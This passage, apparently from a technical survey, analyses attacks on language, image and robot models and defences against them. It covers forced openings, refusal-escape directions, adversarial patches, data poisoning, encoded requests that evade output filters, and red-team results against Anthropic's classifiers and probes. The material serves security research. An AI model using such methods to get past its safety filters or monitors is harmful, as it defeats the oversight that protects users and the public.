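Some common definitions of memorisation have this problem. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues, 2024) discusses one that counts a training text as memorised if any prompt produces it. Under that definition, a model that obeys requests to repeat a text counts as having memorised its entire training set. Another definition counts a text as memorised if its opening words lead the model to complete it. A developer can evade that test by training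 the model to avoid exact completions, even if the text can still be recovered from the weights.

Their alternative takes the length of the prompt into account. The *adversarial compression ratio* of a text is

ACR = (tokens in the text) / (tokens in the shortest prompt that produces it exactly),

under greedy decoding. They call a training text memorised if its ratio is above 1. A request to repeat a text is longer than the text, so it can't push the ratio above 1.

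In one example, researchers asked Llama-2-7B-chat for a famous quotation and searched for extra tokens that would make it give one particular 16-word sentence. Two extra tokens were enough. If the sentence has about 24 tokens, the ratio of output tokens to added tokens is 12. If we also count the request itself as about six tokens of input, the ratio falls to 3. In either case, the prompt is much too short to spell out the sentence. When the model was given a hidden instruction not to provide famous quotations, the plain request failed, but a similarly short addition still produced the sentence.

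The same approach showed that forgetting can be superficial. The researchers trained the small model Phi-1.5 on questions and answers about invented authors, then trained it to forget some of them. After 16 steps, it could no longer complete any of the forgotten answers exactly, but short prompts could still elicit a considerable share of them. The researchers also tested a version of Llama 2 that others had trained to forget Harry Potter. Adversarial prompts that contained no information about the right answers elicited 57% of them from the original model and 50% from the version trained to forget.

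Schwarzschild and colleagues ran controls on the Pythia models, whose training data are public. They found no prompt shorter than the target for any of 100 strings of random tokens, or for any of the news sentences published after training. Pythia-1.4B had memorised almost half of a set of famous quotations by this measure.

The random strings are a weak control because, by the counting limit for typed prompts, at most about one in 50,000 can have a shorter prompt, so any model would pass, whatever it had learned. The news sentences are a better test because ordinary text is predictable. Five prompt tokens have more than 10^23 possible values, compared with an estimated 10^20 sensible texts of twenty tokens, so in principle a short prompt could pick out a sentence the model never saw. Current searches are far less efficient than this, and Fort needed about eight prompt tokens for each output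 token. A ratio above 1 is therefore good evidence today, but better search methods might require a higher threshold. Schwarzschild and colleagues mention possible alternatives, such as the ratio an ordinary compression program achieves on the same text.

A model may have memorised a text even if the ratio is low, since the search may have missed a shorter prompt. A model can also produce some texts from a short prompt without having stored them, such as the numbers from 1 to 1,000. The researchers leave out such cases because their main concern is creative works.

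Recent studies of whole books provide stronger evidence of copying. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) measured how much of 200 books could be extracted from 14 models. For Chinua Achebe's *Things Fall Apart*, the share ranged from 0.18% for Pythia-12B to 31.99% for Llama 3.1 70B. For *The Water Dancer*, it was between 0.63% and 0.91% in every model. If the input alone supplied the text, it would be hard to explain why the models differ so much on one book and so little on the other.

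*Extracting books from production language models* (2026) tested four commercial models by giving each an instruction meant to start the text, then repeatedly asking it to continue. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the first instruction directly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the most complete result, reproducing 95.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* almost word for word in the best configuration. Requests to continue can't supply a novel of roughly 77,000 words, so nearly all of that text must have come from the weights. However, most of the study's experiments, which covered eleven copyrighted books, recovered 10% or less.

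### Measuring what the input supplies

Counting tokens works for prompts but not for free embeddings. Kuratov and colleagues got Llama-3.1-8B to produce 1,568 tokens from a single vector, which would give a ratio of 1,568. But the vector has 4,096 entries, and at 16 bits each it can hold about 65,500 bits, while specifying 1,568 tokens from the model's vocabulary takes only about 26,700 bits. The vector is therefore large enough to contain the whole text, which fits the finding that the method also works for random words.

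Diffusion inversion can't pass a length test either, because the starting noise has exactly as many entries as the latent it produces. A useful measure for images is how much information the tester supplies by choosing the noise. If a random generator would produce suitable noise once in N draws, selecting that noise supplies about log₂ N bits. Choosing the best picture from eight random attempts supplies at most 3 bits, which is far too little to describe a church. With the sampler that halves its noise, setting the noise by hand to produce a latent of all ones supplies more than 19,000 bits.

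The NLL in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* captures only part of this choice, because it depends only on the noise vector's length. A vector of ordinary length may still be one of very few that lead to the subject. A tester can estimate the share of vectors that do by generating pictures from many random ones and counting how often the subject appears. This becomes impractical when the subject is very rare, which is why researchers use inversion.

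Controls help when the amount supplied is hard to calculate. If an untrained network passes the same test, as it did with ordinary inversion, a pass is not evidence of learning. If it fails, the trained model must contribute something, but that may be a general ability to draw or write. A better comparison is between models trained with and without the item in question. *Counterfactual memorisation*, another definition that Schwarzschild and colleagues discuss, makes this exact:

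mem(y) = average performance on y of models trained with y − average performance on y of models trained without y.

They consider it impractical for legal disputes because it requires training many large models. For concept erasure, researchers could start by training two small image models, one with images of churches and one without. If TINA+ reconstructed churches equally well from both, its success on an erased model would not show that the model had retained the concept.

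## What an attacker must control and know

A *threat model* describes what an attacker can change, what they can see and what they want. The surjectivity theorems apply to an attacker who can set input vectors to any value and already knows the output vector they want. Real attackers usually have less control, and many do not know which output vector to aim for.

### Who controls each input

| Input | Who can set it | What the theory establishes | What experiments have found |
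|---|---|---|---|
| Typed prompt | Any user | There are too few prompts to produce most hidden states | Searches force many single tokens, but exact longer texts need long prompts |
| Free embeddings | Anyone with the weights | Some input produces each sequence of hidden states | Searches found vectors for all 45 texts in GPT-2, and one vector for up to 1,568 tokens in Llama-3.1-8B |
| Picture sent to a multimodal language model | Any user, or whoever made the picture | No surjectivity theorem applies, because an encoder limits the vectors | Specially made pictures have led models to produce undesirable text |
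| Starting noise of an image generator | Normally the server | Some noise produces each latent | Inversion approximately reconstructs pictures unlike the training images |
| A robot's sensor readings | Whoever can alter the scene, within physical limits | Theorem 4.2 covers every action sequence, if each reading can be any vector | Printed patches make robots fail, but choosing what they do instead is harder |

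Someone who holds a language model's weights can feed it any vectors, so the theorem applies to them in full. But they also need it least, because they can retrain the model until it is no longer safe and then ask for harmful text, as Jiang and Haghtalab mention in their survey of attacks.

An attacker who can't change the weights may still be able to set a continuous input, most commonly a picture. In a multimodal language model, an encoder network turns each picture into a series of vectors, which enter the transformer alongside the embeddings of the typed words. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, or about 1.2 million bits at 8 bits each, while a prompt of twenty GPT-2 tokens has about 312 bits. A small change to the pixels makes a small change to the vectors, so gradients are more useful for searching over pictures than over tokens.

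Surjectivity still doesn't carry over to pictures. Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so a continuous encoder can only produce vectors up to a certain length. The encoder may also produce more numbers than it receives. If an encoder built from ordinary layers turns the 150,528 values into 256 vectors of 4,096 numbers each, its possible outputs have zero volume in the space of all such sets of vectors. But an attacker needs only a few of those possible outputs. Jiang and Haghtalab list several studies in which specially made pictures led multimodal models to produce undesirable output. Some of those attacks required knowledge of only the encoder, and many models use a public one such as CLIP.

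An attacker can also have partial control over the starting noise. Many image services let users upload a picture to modify. In SDEdit, an early method, the software adds noise to the picture and runs the sampler from there (Hong, Son and colleagues, 2025, *DIA*). The user then sets part of the starting vector but can't cancel the random part, because the server draws it afterwards. Jiang and Haghtalab cite Zeng and colleagues (2024) as an example of harmful starting noise, but that paper's title describes an attack through an image-to-image model's input picture.

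### Why a pre-image reveals no secrets

An attacker must specify an output before computing a pre-image for it. Suppose they want an eight-digit access code that a model saw during training. If the model can produce every text, it can produce all 100 million codes, and the attacker may be able to find an input for any one of them. But they can't tell from those inputs which code is right. Jiang and Haghtalab make the same point about requests to repeat a text, noting that anyone who makes a model repeat dangerous instructions already has them.

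They also describe an important exception. An attacker may know how a harmful answer would begin without knowing the rest. Let a be a known opening, such as a phrase of agreement, and let b be the unknown continuation. For an input x,

P(a followed by b | x) = P(a | x) × P(b | x, a).

Suppose a model agrees to a certain request once in 1,000 attempts and, after agreeing, gives a full answer half the time. An ordinary request then gets a full answer once in 2,000 attempts. An input that forces the model to begin by agreeing raises this to one in two, provided it doesn't change how often agreement leads to a full answer. The attacker supplies only the opening words of agreement, and the information in the rest of the answer comes from the model's training.

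Surjectivity, where it applies, concerns only the first factor. An input that forces the opening may also change the second factor, and many pre-images of the opening are useless to the attacker, such as a request to say "Certainly!" and then stop. The model may also agree and then refuse, or invent an answer because it never learned the correct one.

Whether a forced opening leads to a harmful answer depends on the model. In Mishra and colleagues' experiments, fixing the first word of the reply usually worked on one model and never on another. Jiang and Haghtalab leave open how much of an output an attacker must know to find an input that produces something close to it.

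### Steering a robot through its sensors

For a robot, the harmful output can be simple, and the attacker may know it in advance. Jiang and Haghtalab give the example of a drone that hits an object at destructive speed. An attacker who knows where the object is can work out a path to it. The movement causes the harm, so the attacker doesn't need to learn anything from the model.

Their Theorem 4.2 concerns a transformer that controls a robot. Its input alternates between observations and past actions, a₁, b₁, a₂, b₂ and so on up to the latest observation a_t, and its output is the action b_t. All are vectors of the same length. According to the theorem, an attacker who can choose every observation can make the controller produce almost any sequence of actions. The proof finds the observations one at a time.

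1. The first action depends only on the first observation. The controller is a stack of pre-normalised layers, so some a₁ produces the chosen b₁.
2. We now hold a₁ and b₁ fixed. Attention looks only backwards, so the hidden states at these two positions stay the same whatever a₂ is.
3. At the position of a₂, each layer therefore adds a continuous function of a normalised vector to its input. By Theorem 3.1, some a₂ produces the chosen b₂.
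4. We repeat this for each later action, with everything before it held fixed.

Jiang and Haghtalab state the result as "almost always surjective", but like Theorem 3.1, it needs no exceptions among the weights or the actions.

Consider a controller that handles one number at a time, with

b₁ = a₁

b₂ = a₂ + b₁/√(b₁² + 1).

To get the actions 3 and then −3, we set a₁ = 3. The second step adds 3/√10 ≈ 0.95, so a₂ must be about −3.95.

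Now suppose that the observation is the robot's own position and that each action is the distance it moves. The attacker can then choose the first action but not the second. Placing the robot at position 3 produces the first action they wanted, which moves the robot to position 6. Its sensor then reads 6 instead of the −3.95 needed for the second action, so the controller computes about 6.95 instead of −3.

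The theorem applies to an attacker who can choose each observation freely, but a real robot's earlier actions help determine what it observes next. Jiang and Haghtalab suggest that the attacker could play the robot a video. A video can control what the robot's camera sees but not the readings from its joint sensors, and the camera images still have to pass through an encoder.

The sizes of the vectors matter too. If a robot has 50 sensor readings and its controller turns them into a vector of 200 numbers, the possible observation vectors have zero volume in the 200-dimensional space. But the motors may need only seven numbers, and many output vectors can lead to the same motor command. Theorem 4.2 does not establish whether real sensor readings can produce every motor command.

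### What experiments on robots have achieved

A *vision-language-action model*, or VLA, takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and outputs motor commands. Most of the attack studies use LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm handles household objects. Depending on the study, an attack counts as successful if the robot fails its task, stops moving or does something the attacker chose. Only the last criterion tests the kind of control that surjectivity describes.

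It is easy to make a vision-language-action (VLA) model fail. In *When Alignment Fails* (2025), Yan, Xie and colleagues tested OpenVLA, an open-weight VLA. Random black and white specks in the camera image made it fail 85% of its tasks, and adding them requires no knowledge of the model. A patch on the robot's arm, designed with full access to the model, made it fail every task.

An attacker may not need access to the model they attack. *One Patch, Many Policies* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a patch designed using one open model, FastWAM, and tested in simulation on others. On LaWAM, one version of the patch reduced the average success rate from 99% to 42%, compared with 92% for a random patch. On FastWAM itself, it reduced success from 95.5% to 35%, but a random patch alone reduced it to 62%. By placing the same patch near a different object, the researchers could select which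 object the robot mishandled, but they did not choose what the robot did instead.

Patches also work outside simulation. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) reports physical trials, 50 per condition, in which the robot's success rate fell from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another. The attacker needed some of the model's internal signals and a record of the start of the robot's movement.

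*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes natural-looking patches designed to push a robot towards a chosen action, but its success rates appear to count failed tasks, whether or not the robot performed that action. The paper reports 100% success on OpenVLA when the attacker had full access, and 86% when the attacker could only submit inputs and see the resulting actions. The latter rate was 79% for patches designed on a version trained with real-world data. By the same measure, the "attack" succeeds 23.5% of the time with no patch and 39.5% of the time with a harmless one. The 23.5% figure equals the ordinary failure rate for OpenVLA reported in *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues, 2026). In the patch test on a real arm, the chosen action was to stay still.

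Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *AttackVLA*, compared many attacks on the same three models in simulation. The table shows four of them.

| Attack | What counts as success | OpenVLA | SpatialVLA | π₀-FAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch in the camera's view | The robot fails its task | 100% | 55% | 25% |
| Altered camera image | The arm stays still | 95% | 73% | 60% |
| Added text in the instruction | The arm stays still | 79% | 7% | 0% |
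| Poisoned training data | The robot performs a chosen sequence of actions | 75% | 52% | 48% |

Puthumanaillam and colleagues describe the text attack by Jones, Robey and colleagues (June 2025) as showing that added text can drive OpenVLA to chosen movements and sustain them over many steps. OpenVLA picks each of the seven numbers in an action from 256 values, so it has about 7 × 10^16 possible single actions. If each had an instruction that produced it, OpenVLA would be surjective from text to single actions. The retest measured only whether the arm stayed still, so it neither confirms nor rules this out. The same method rarely worked on SpatialVLA and never on π₀-FAST, so success on OpenVLA is weak evidence about other models. Li and colleagues attribute the differences mainly to how each model encodes its actions.

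Even if some instruction could select each single action, there would be too few short instructions to select every long sequence, because a hundred steps allow about 10^1686 sequences. Li and colleagues assumed that an attacker who wanted a robot to perform a chosen long sequence could tamper with the training data. After the attacker altered 4% of the demonstrations, a trigger in the scene and the instruction produced the chosen sequence in an average of 58% of simulated trials and in 50% of trials on a real arm. This attacker doesn't have to search for a pre-image, because training on the altered demonstrations makes the model respond to a convenient one.

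Puthumanaillam and colleagues achieved more control without touching the training data. Their attacker could change only the instruction, but could test many versions on the model beforehand. The altered instruction had to look like the original and could not mention the attacker's goal. For example, a misspelling of "stove" made a robot put a bowl on a plate instead of on the stove. Across nine models, the attack achieved the chosen outcome in 83% to 97.5% of eligible episodes, changing about 3.4 characters on average. Altered instructions also redirected a real robot arm.

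An episode was eligible only if the robot could complete both the original task and the attacker's task when asked directly. OpenVLA completed the attacker's task in 69% of episodes when asked directly, so the attack could have worked in at most about 64% of all its episodes. The attacker could also have typed their task openly, so the attack lets them disguise a request for something the robot already does, but it doesn't show control over arbitrary movements. *SABER* (2026) considers a similar attacker, who can make only small, plausible edits to the instruction and can't see inside the model.

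### Watermarks and protected pictures

Diffusion inversion is also useful for defence. A company's server controls the starting noise of the pictures it generates, so it can watermark them by giving that noise a secret pattern that still looks random. To check a picture later, the company uses inversion to compute the picture's starting noise and looks for the pattern.

The inversion doesn't have to be exact to detect the watermark. Suppose the pattern fixes the signs of 256 of the 16,384 entries in the noise. In noise recovered from an unrelated picture, about 128 of those signs should match by chance, with a standard deviation of 8. If inversion recovers 75% of the signs correctly, a watermarked picture gives about 192 matches, which is eight standard deviations above chance.

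To identify a picture as its own, the company has to find its secret pattern in the starting noise. Recovering some starting noise isn't enough, because an ordinary photograph's latent also has a pre-image when the sampler is surjective. Anyone who runs the model on their own machine can leave the pattern out, and an attacker who learns it could put it in pictures the company never generated.

The owner of a photograph may instead want inversion to fail, so that other people can't use it to edit the picture. Hong and colleagues developed two ways to disrupt inversion by slightly changing the pixels. DIA-PT makes inversion move the picture's latent as far as possible from its starting point. DIA-R makes the reconstructed picture as different as possible from the original. They tested both on 700 pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and nine combinations of inversion and editing methods. The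 table gives CLIP scores for how well the edited pictures matched the editor's prompt in four of the combinations. Lower scores mean better protection.

| Inversion method | Editing method | Unprotected | DIA-PT | DIA-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDIM | MasaCtrl | 25.0 | 18.3 | 19.3 |
| Negative-prompt | Prompt-to-Prompt | 25.5 | 17.5 | 15.1 |
| DDIM | Prompt-to-Prompt | 25.9 | 26.0 | 26.0 |
| Direct | Prompt-to-Prompt | 25.8 | 26.1 | 26.3 |

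By this measure, the protection had no effect on the last two combinations. Hong and colleagues explain that these methods edit so aggressively that they don't preserve the original content even in unprotected pictures. Protection also weakened as sampling steps rose from 20 to 1,000, though the new protection methods still disrupted editing at 1,000 steps.

If the sampler is surjective, some starting noise still produces a protected picture's latent exactly. DIA disrupts the approximate methods that editors use to find that noise. Hong and colleagues did not test exactly reversible samplers such as EDICT or O-BELM, so an editor who uses one might get around the protection.

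The photograph's owner also needs white-box access to a diffusion model to compute the changes, and the protection may not work against an editor who uses a different model. An editor can try to remove the changes before editing the photograph. JPEG compression and cropping weakened the protection only slightly in the main tests, but Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their method, like earlier ones, is still vulnerable to such removal.

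## Which defences remain

An attack based on surjectivity succeeds only if the attacker can find and enter an input that produces the harmful output, and the output reaches the user unchanged. If the attacker doesn't already know the harmful content, the model must also have learned it. Each defence makes one of these conditions impossible or harder to meet.

### Training a model to refuse

Safety training changes a model's weights, but by Theorem 3.2 every sequence of hidden states still has a pre-image. Training can therefore only change which inputs work and how hard they are to find. If training reduces the share of prompts that work from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million, someone who tries prompts at random needs a thousand times as many attempts. The same training may slow a gradient-guided search much less.

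Some methods train against attacks on the hidden states. In *latent adversarial training*, an automated adversary changes the hidden states to bring out unwanted behaviour, and the model learns to behave well anyway. *Circuit breaking* trains the model so that its hidden states for harmful text are at right angles to their original directions, while those for harmless text stay the same.

Surjectivity limits what such training can achieve. The blocks above any layer also form a surjective stack, so someone who can change the hidden states at that layer by any amount can produce any final states. The change needed at each position has length at most ‖y − h‖ + C, where h is the current state, y is the desired final state and C is the most that the remaining blocks can move a vector. Training can make the necessary change larger, but not infinite.

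*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested both methods on a language model with 6.9 billion parameters, using biology questions as a harmless stand-in for knowledge about biological weapons. Circuit breaking suppressed the model's answers with little loss of general ability. Adding latent adversarial training made little difference overall, though it improved resistance to some prompt attacks. But fine-tuning the protected models on Wikipedia text unrelated to biology quickly removed the protection. The paper also reports that fine-tuning can consistently undo earlier safeguards of this kind within several hundred steps.

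Protection against text attacks can also be much stronger than protection against white-box ones, as Mishra and colleagues' steering experiments showed.

### Directions that lead away from refusal

Theorem 3.2 does not establish how far a successful input is from an ordinary harmful request. *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (Chen, Liu and Cao, 2026) studies whether small changes to a request's embeddings can stop a model from refusing without changing how it interprets the request. The paper calls the directions of such changes *refusal-escape directions*.

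Suppose an input consists of two numbers, harmfulness m and style s, and the model refuses whenever the score 2m − 0.5s is above zero. With m = 1 and s = 0, the score is 2 and the model refuses. Increasing s is a refusal-escape direction, because raising it to 5 lowers the score to −0.5 and the model answers an equally harmful request.

In a real model, we start with the gradient, the direction in embedding space that moves the model most quickly from refusing towards answering. We then remove every part that would change how the model interprets the harmful request. If anything is left, it is a refusal-escape direction. Chen and colleagues prove that in a pre-normalised transformer this remainder is an exact sum of contributions from attention, the MLPs, normalisation, the residual connections and the final hidden state. The final hidden state contributes when something besides the request's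 harmful meaning helps decide whether the model refuses.

They argue that attention and the MLPs would have to cancel the contributions from the other parts and still produce useful answers to harmless requests. Their Theorem 1 turns this into a trade-off between safety and usefulness. Two real-analytic functions that agree on a small open region also agree on the whole connected region around it. So if the model must compute one function to cancel the escape directions near harmful requests and a different one to answer harmless requests, no setting of the weights can do both exactly.

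The theorem depends on the word "exactly". For example, the function 1/(1 + e^(−1000x)) is real-analytic, so it can't equal 0 throughout one region and 1 throughout another. But it is below 10^−43 for every x below −0.1 and equally close to 1 for every x above 0.1, so the difference has no practical effect. A model might similarly remove nearly all of its escape directions and remain useful. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that partial suppression may be enough, and do not prove that the two required functions differ in every model.

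The experiments used 100 pairs of prompts for each combination of five models and five attack methods. Each pair contained a harmful request that the model refused and a jailbreak version that it answered. The prompts were padded with blank vectors to equal length, and the input was then moved in a straight line through embedding space from the refused prompt to the successful one. According to an automated judge, many attacks worked within the first 5% of the path. A small change is therefore often enough to get past a refusal, but the intermediate inputs are embeddings that don't correspond to tokens, so a user can't type them.

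Chen and colleagues report that refusal-escape directions account for nearly all of the shift from refusing to answering. Their definitions make this result likely, because they treat the original prompt's entire gradient as the direction of harmful meaning, so any effect of the added positions counts as escape. They leave two tests for future work: comparing successful jailbreaks with failed ones, and checking whether suppressing these directions prevents attacks.

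### Keeping the content out of the training data

A developer can also remove dangerous material from the training data. The model is still surjective, but it can't supply facts it never learned, so an attacker who forces it to begin with "Certainly!" may get an invented answer.

O'Brien and colleagues trained models from scratch on filtered data. They flagged every document containing at least two terms from a blocklist. In the stricter version, they removed all flagged documents, which made up 8.42% of the main training set. In the other version, they used a small classifier to select which flagged documents to remove in the last phase of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and they observed no loss of unrelated abilities.

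The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant biology text. That is more than ten times what the circuit-breaking methods withstood, but the attack took only about 17 hours on two H200 GPUs. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that attackers may find good training text harder to obtain than computing power. The data and test questions they used cost over $200,000 to create.

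Filtering doesn't help when the attacker supplies the missing facts. The filtered models did well on questions that came with a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking reduced this ability, but no combination of defences resisted an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. The model may add little in such cases, because an attacker who can find the passage can get the answer from it directly.

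Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original four-option test, where random guessing would score 25%. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and used a second test that didn't show the options together. Attacks on the hidden states raised the filtered models' scores on the multiple-choice test but not on the second, so those attacks may have taught the models to guess better rather than recovered any knowledge of biology.

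Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for behaviour. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to attack. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents, while a model can learn to be rude or compliant from almost anything. Training the filtered models on deliberately false biology didn't help, and often raised their scores. All of these models were small, so it is unclear how much a more capable model could work out from the remaining material.

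### Restricting what users can enter

A chatbot that accepts only typed text doesn't let users choose arbitrary embeddings, so the surjectivity theorem doesn't cover what they can do. For example, the one-number layer x − 3x/√(x² + 1) never produces an output above about 1.09 when its only tokens are 0, 2 and 4. If the harmful outputs were those above 2, a user could not produce one. Real vocabularies allow far more prompts, so restricting users to text removes the guarantee that some input produces a given output, but it doesn't prove that no such input exists.

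Services often give some of this control back by accepting images, which are nearly continuous inputs, or by letting customers write the first words of the reply, so they don't need to find a prompt that forces those words. Hiding gradients and hidden states makes searching harder, but an attacker may be able to search on a similar public model instead. In the robot experiments, a patch designed on one model also worked on others.

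For image generators, the server can draw the starting noise itself. Some services let the customer choose a seed, a number the software uses to compute the noise. If the seed has 32 bits, the customer can choose among about 4.3 billion starting vectors, far too few to find the noise for one exact picture. But if one random draw in a million produces some forbidden subject, about 4,300 seeds will produce it. Server-drawn noise therefore protects better against a particular image than against a whole category of images.

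### What random sampling adds

If the software samples tokens at random, an input no longer determines the output. Suppose an attacker has found an input that gives each token of a chosen text a probability of 99%. A text of 100 tokens then appears exactly as intended in 37% of attempts, and a text of 1,000 tokens about once in 23,000. Random sampling is therefore an obstacle to forcing long texts word for word, but an attacker who needs only the meaning can accept many variations.

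Randomness can also help the attacker. A model that complies with a request in 1 of 1,000 random samples may refuse every time under greedy decoding. With random sampling, an attacker who tries about 700 times has an even chance of getting at least one answer.

Sampling adds no protection if the user can turn it off. Many services let customers lower the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are. Jiang and Haghtalab treat temperatures near zero as deterministic. Fresh noise in a diffusion sampler stops a person who controls only the starting noise from determining the image, but anyone who runs the model can switch to a deterministic sampler.

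### Checking the output

A filter that checks the output changes the function that the user has access to. Let f be the model, B the set of outputs that the filter blocks and r a refusal message outside B. The combined system is

g(x) = f(x) if f(x) is outside B, and r otherwise.

No input makes g produce an output in B, whatever the weights of f. If f is surjective, g can still produce every output outside B, so a perfect filter would leave every harmless output reachable.

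Filtering inputs is harder than filtering outputs because an input filter has to block every input that produces a harmful output. In the one-number layer, blocking the input 0 leaves two other inputs that produce the output 0, while an output filter only has to block 0.

Real filters miss some harmful outputs. If f is surjective, each of these outputs has an input that produces it, so someone who can set the input freely can produce any of them, although they may not know which outputs the filter misses.

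Even a low error rate matters when attackers can keep trying. If a filter catches 99% of attacks and its errors are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts gets through is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. For a filter that catches 99.9%, it is about 10%. Real attempts are rarely independent. Repeating a blocked prompt may fail every time, while an attacker who learns from each failure may succeed more often than the formula predicts. A provider can also suspend accounts that trigger the filter repeatedly.

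A filter still misses the same kinds of harmful replies when it has more replies to choose from. Suppose 10% of a model's replies are harmful, and the filter catches 99% of these and passes every harmless reply. If the software generates new replies until one passes, about 0.11% of the replies that users receive are harmful, no matter how many times it can retry.

Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) report a similar pattern in tests of several language models in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*. Harmful outputs became less common as the filters could examine more replies, but the rate levelled off above zero. The remaining rate is not a reliable measure of real harm because they labelled harm with a keyword rule, which can flag a harmless explanation of a cyberattack and miss harmful advice that doesn't contain the keywords.

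### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

Anthropic has published the most detailed results for filters on a deployed chatbot. It trains classifiers on artificial conversations generated from a "constitution", a set of written rules about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. After several changes to reduce false alarms, the system described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) raised the share of refused requests by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations. It also increased the cost of running the model by 23.7%.

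That system checked the prompt and the reply separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how attackers could spread a request across harmless-looking text, or have the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only alongside the prompt. These tricks also made the model less capable. On a test of difficult science questions, two such attacks reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other.

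The researchers replaced the separate checks with an *exchange classifier*, which reads each part of the reply together with the prompt. To reduce computation, they then put a classifier that needs less compute in front of it and passed on only suspicious conversations. In the final version, this first classifier is a *linear probe*, which computes a weighted sum of the model's own hidden states. For a model with 27 billion parameters, a probe takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion. The final system sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier.

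Anthropic paid people to look for attacks on each system. They had to find a single strategy that would make the model answer eight dangerous questions. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions, with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| System | Added computing cost, relative to the first row | Refusals on real traffic | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attacks that worked on all eight questions |
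|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output checks | 100% | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two external classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Linear probe, then external classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

At a refusal rate of 0.05%, a service with ten million requests a day would refuse 5,000 of them. The rate reported for the 2025 system would mean 38,000 extra refusals a day.

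The evidence for greater security is weaker. At the rate in the first row, testers would be expected to find about 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts. If discoveries are independent, the chance of finding one or none is 12%. The questions and rewards also changed between some rounds. Nobody in the paid programme found an attack on the third system that worked on all eight questions, but outside experts did, using automated tools and considerable effort. Testers found no such attack on the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours, which shows that it is hard to break but doesn't prove that it is unbreakable.

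A probe also gives the attacker a second condition to meet. Surjectivity guarantees that some input produces any chosen final hidden states, but that input also determines the states at every earlier layer, so the attacker can't choose both freely. The theorem therefore leaves open whether any input produces a harmful answer and a harmless probe reading. Such an input may exist, because many different final states lead to the same text.

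### Theoretical limits on filtering

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues argue in *LLM Censorship* (2023) that no filter can reliably judge an output by its meaning. Suppose the only possible replies are A and B, which are harmless, and C, which is forbidden. A user asks the model to swap A and C, so an output of A now stands for C, and the filter can't distinguish it from an ordinary A. If users might be using any such code, every reply could stand for C, so the filter must block either everything or nothing.

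The proof assumes that the model can apply any code accurately and that the filter has no information about which code the user chose. Existing models often make mistakes with complicated codes, as the drop in Claude's accuracy suggests. A classifier that checks the prompt along with the output may also receive the instructions for the code, which is why Anthropic started checking the two together.

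Glukhov and colleagues reply that a prompt can contain a program whose effect is hard to predict without running it. By Rice's theorem, no general method can decide from a program's text whether its behaviour has a given property. They acknowledge that the theorem strictly applies only to idealised computers with unlimited memory. But virus scanners on real computers face much the same difficulty.

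They also describe users who split a forbidden task into harmless requests and combine the answers themselves. Even a perfect check of each reply would miss this, but the user has to know how to combine the answers. Glukhov and colleagues therefore recommend treating misuse as a security problem, by controlling who has access and monitoring users. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) also recommends that filters check earlier turns of the conversation, and that developers combine these filters with monitors of the model's hidden states.

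Another argument relies on the filter having less computing time than the model. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses *time-lock puzzles*, which are quick to create but slow to solve. An attacker hides a harmful instruction in a puzzle that looks like random data, then uses that data to make the random choices in writing an innocent-looking prompt. A specially built model recovers the data, solves the puzzle and follows the instruction. If such puzzles exist, no filter that runs much faster than the model can distinguish these prompts from innocent ones.

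They also prove a theorem about output filters that applies even when the filter has more computing time than the model. It assumes that neither the model nor the filter can directly measure whether an output is harmful. Their example is a business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain clients. The theorem does not apply when a filter can recognise the harm from the text, as with explicit instructions for making a weapon.

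These theorems do not show that filters for ordinary models must fail, because ordinary models are not built to solve hidden puzzles. Ball and colleagues respond that contrived weaknesses sometimes become real ones, and cite a flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain that thieves used to steal over $60 million in 2016. They add that any filter as powerful as the model would take a lot of computation to run and would need to be safe too.

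A later version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026), adds experiments with 1,097 jailbreak prompts and two small public filters. Llama Guard let through 34% of the prompts and ShieldGemma 79%. When the prompts were encoded, Llama Guard let through between 66% and 88%, depending on the code. Both filters were much weaker than Anthropic's final system. The theorem also only partly covers that system, because its probe reads the model's hidden states, which may reveal an encoded instruction once the model has decoded it.

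All of these results concern the worst case. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) makes a similar qualification about proofs that verifying a model's alignment is hard. Those proofs limit the prospect of a general verification method, but some restricted systems may still be easy to check.

### Limiting what a robot can do

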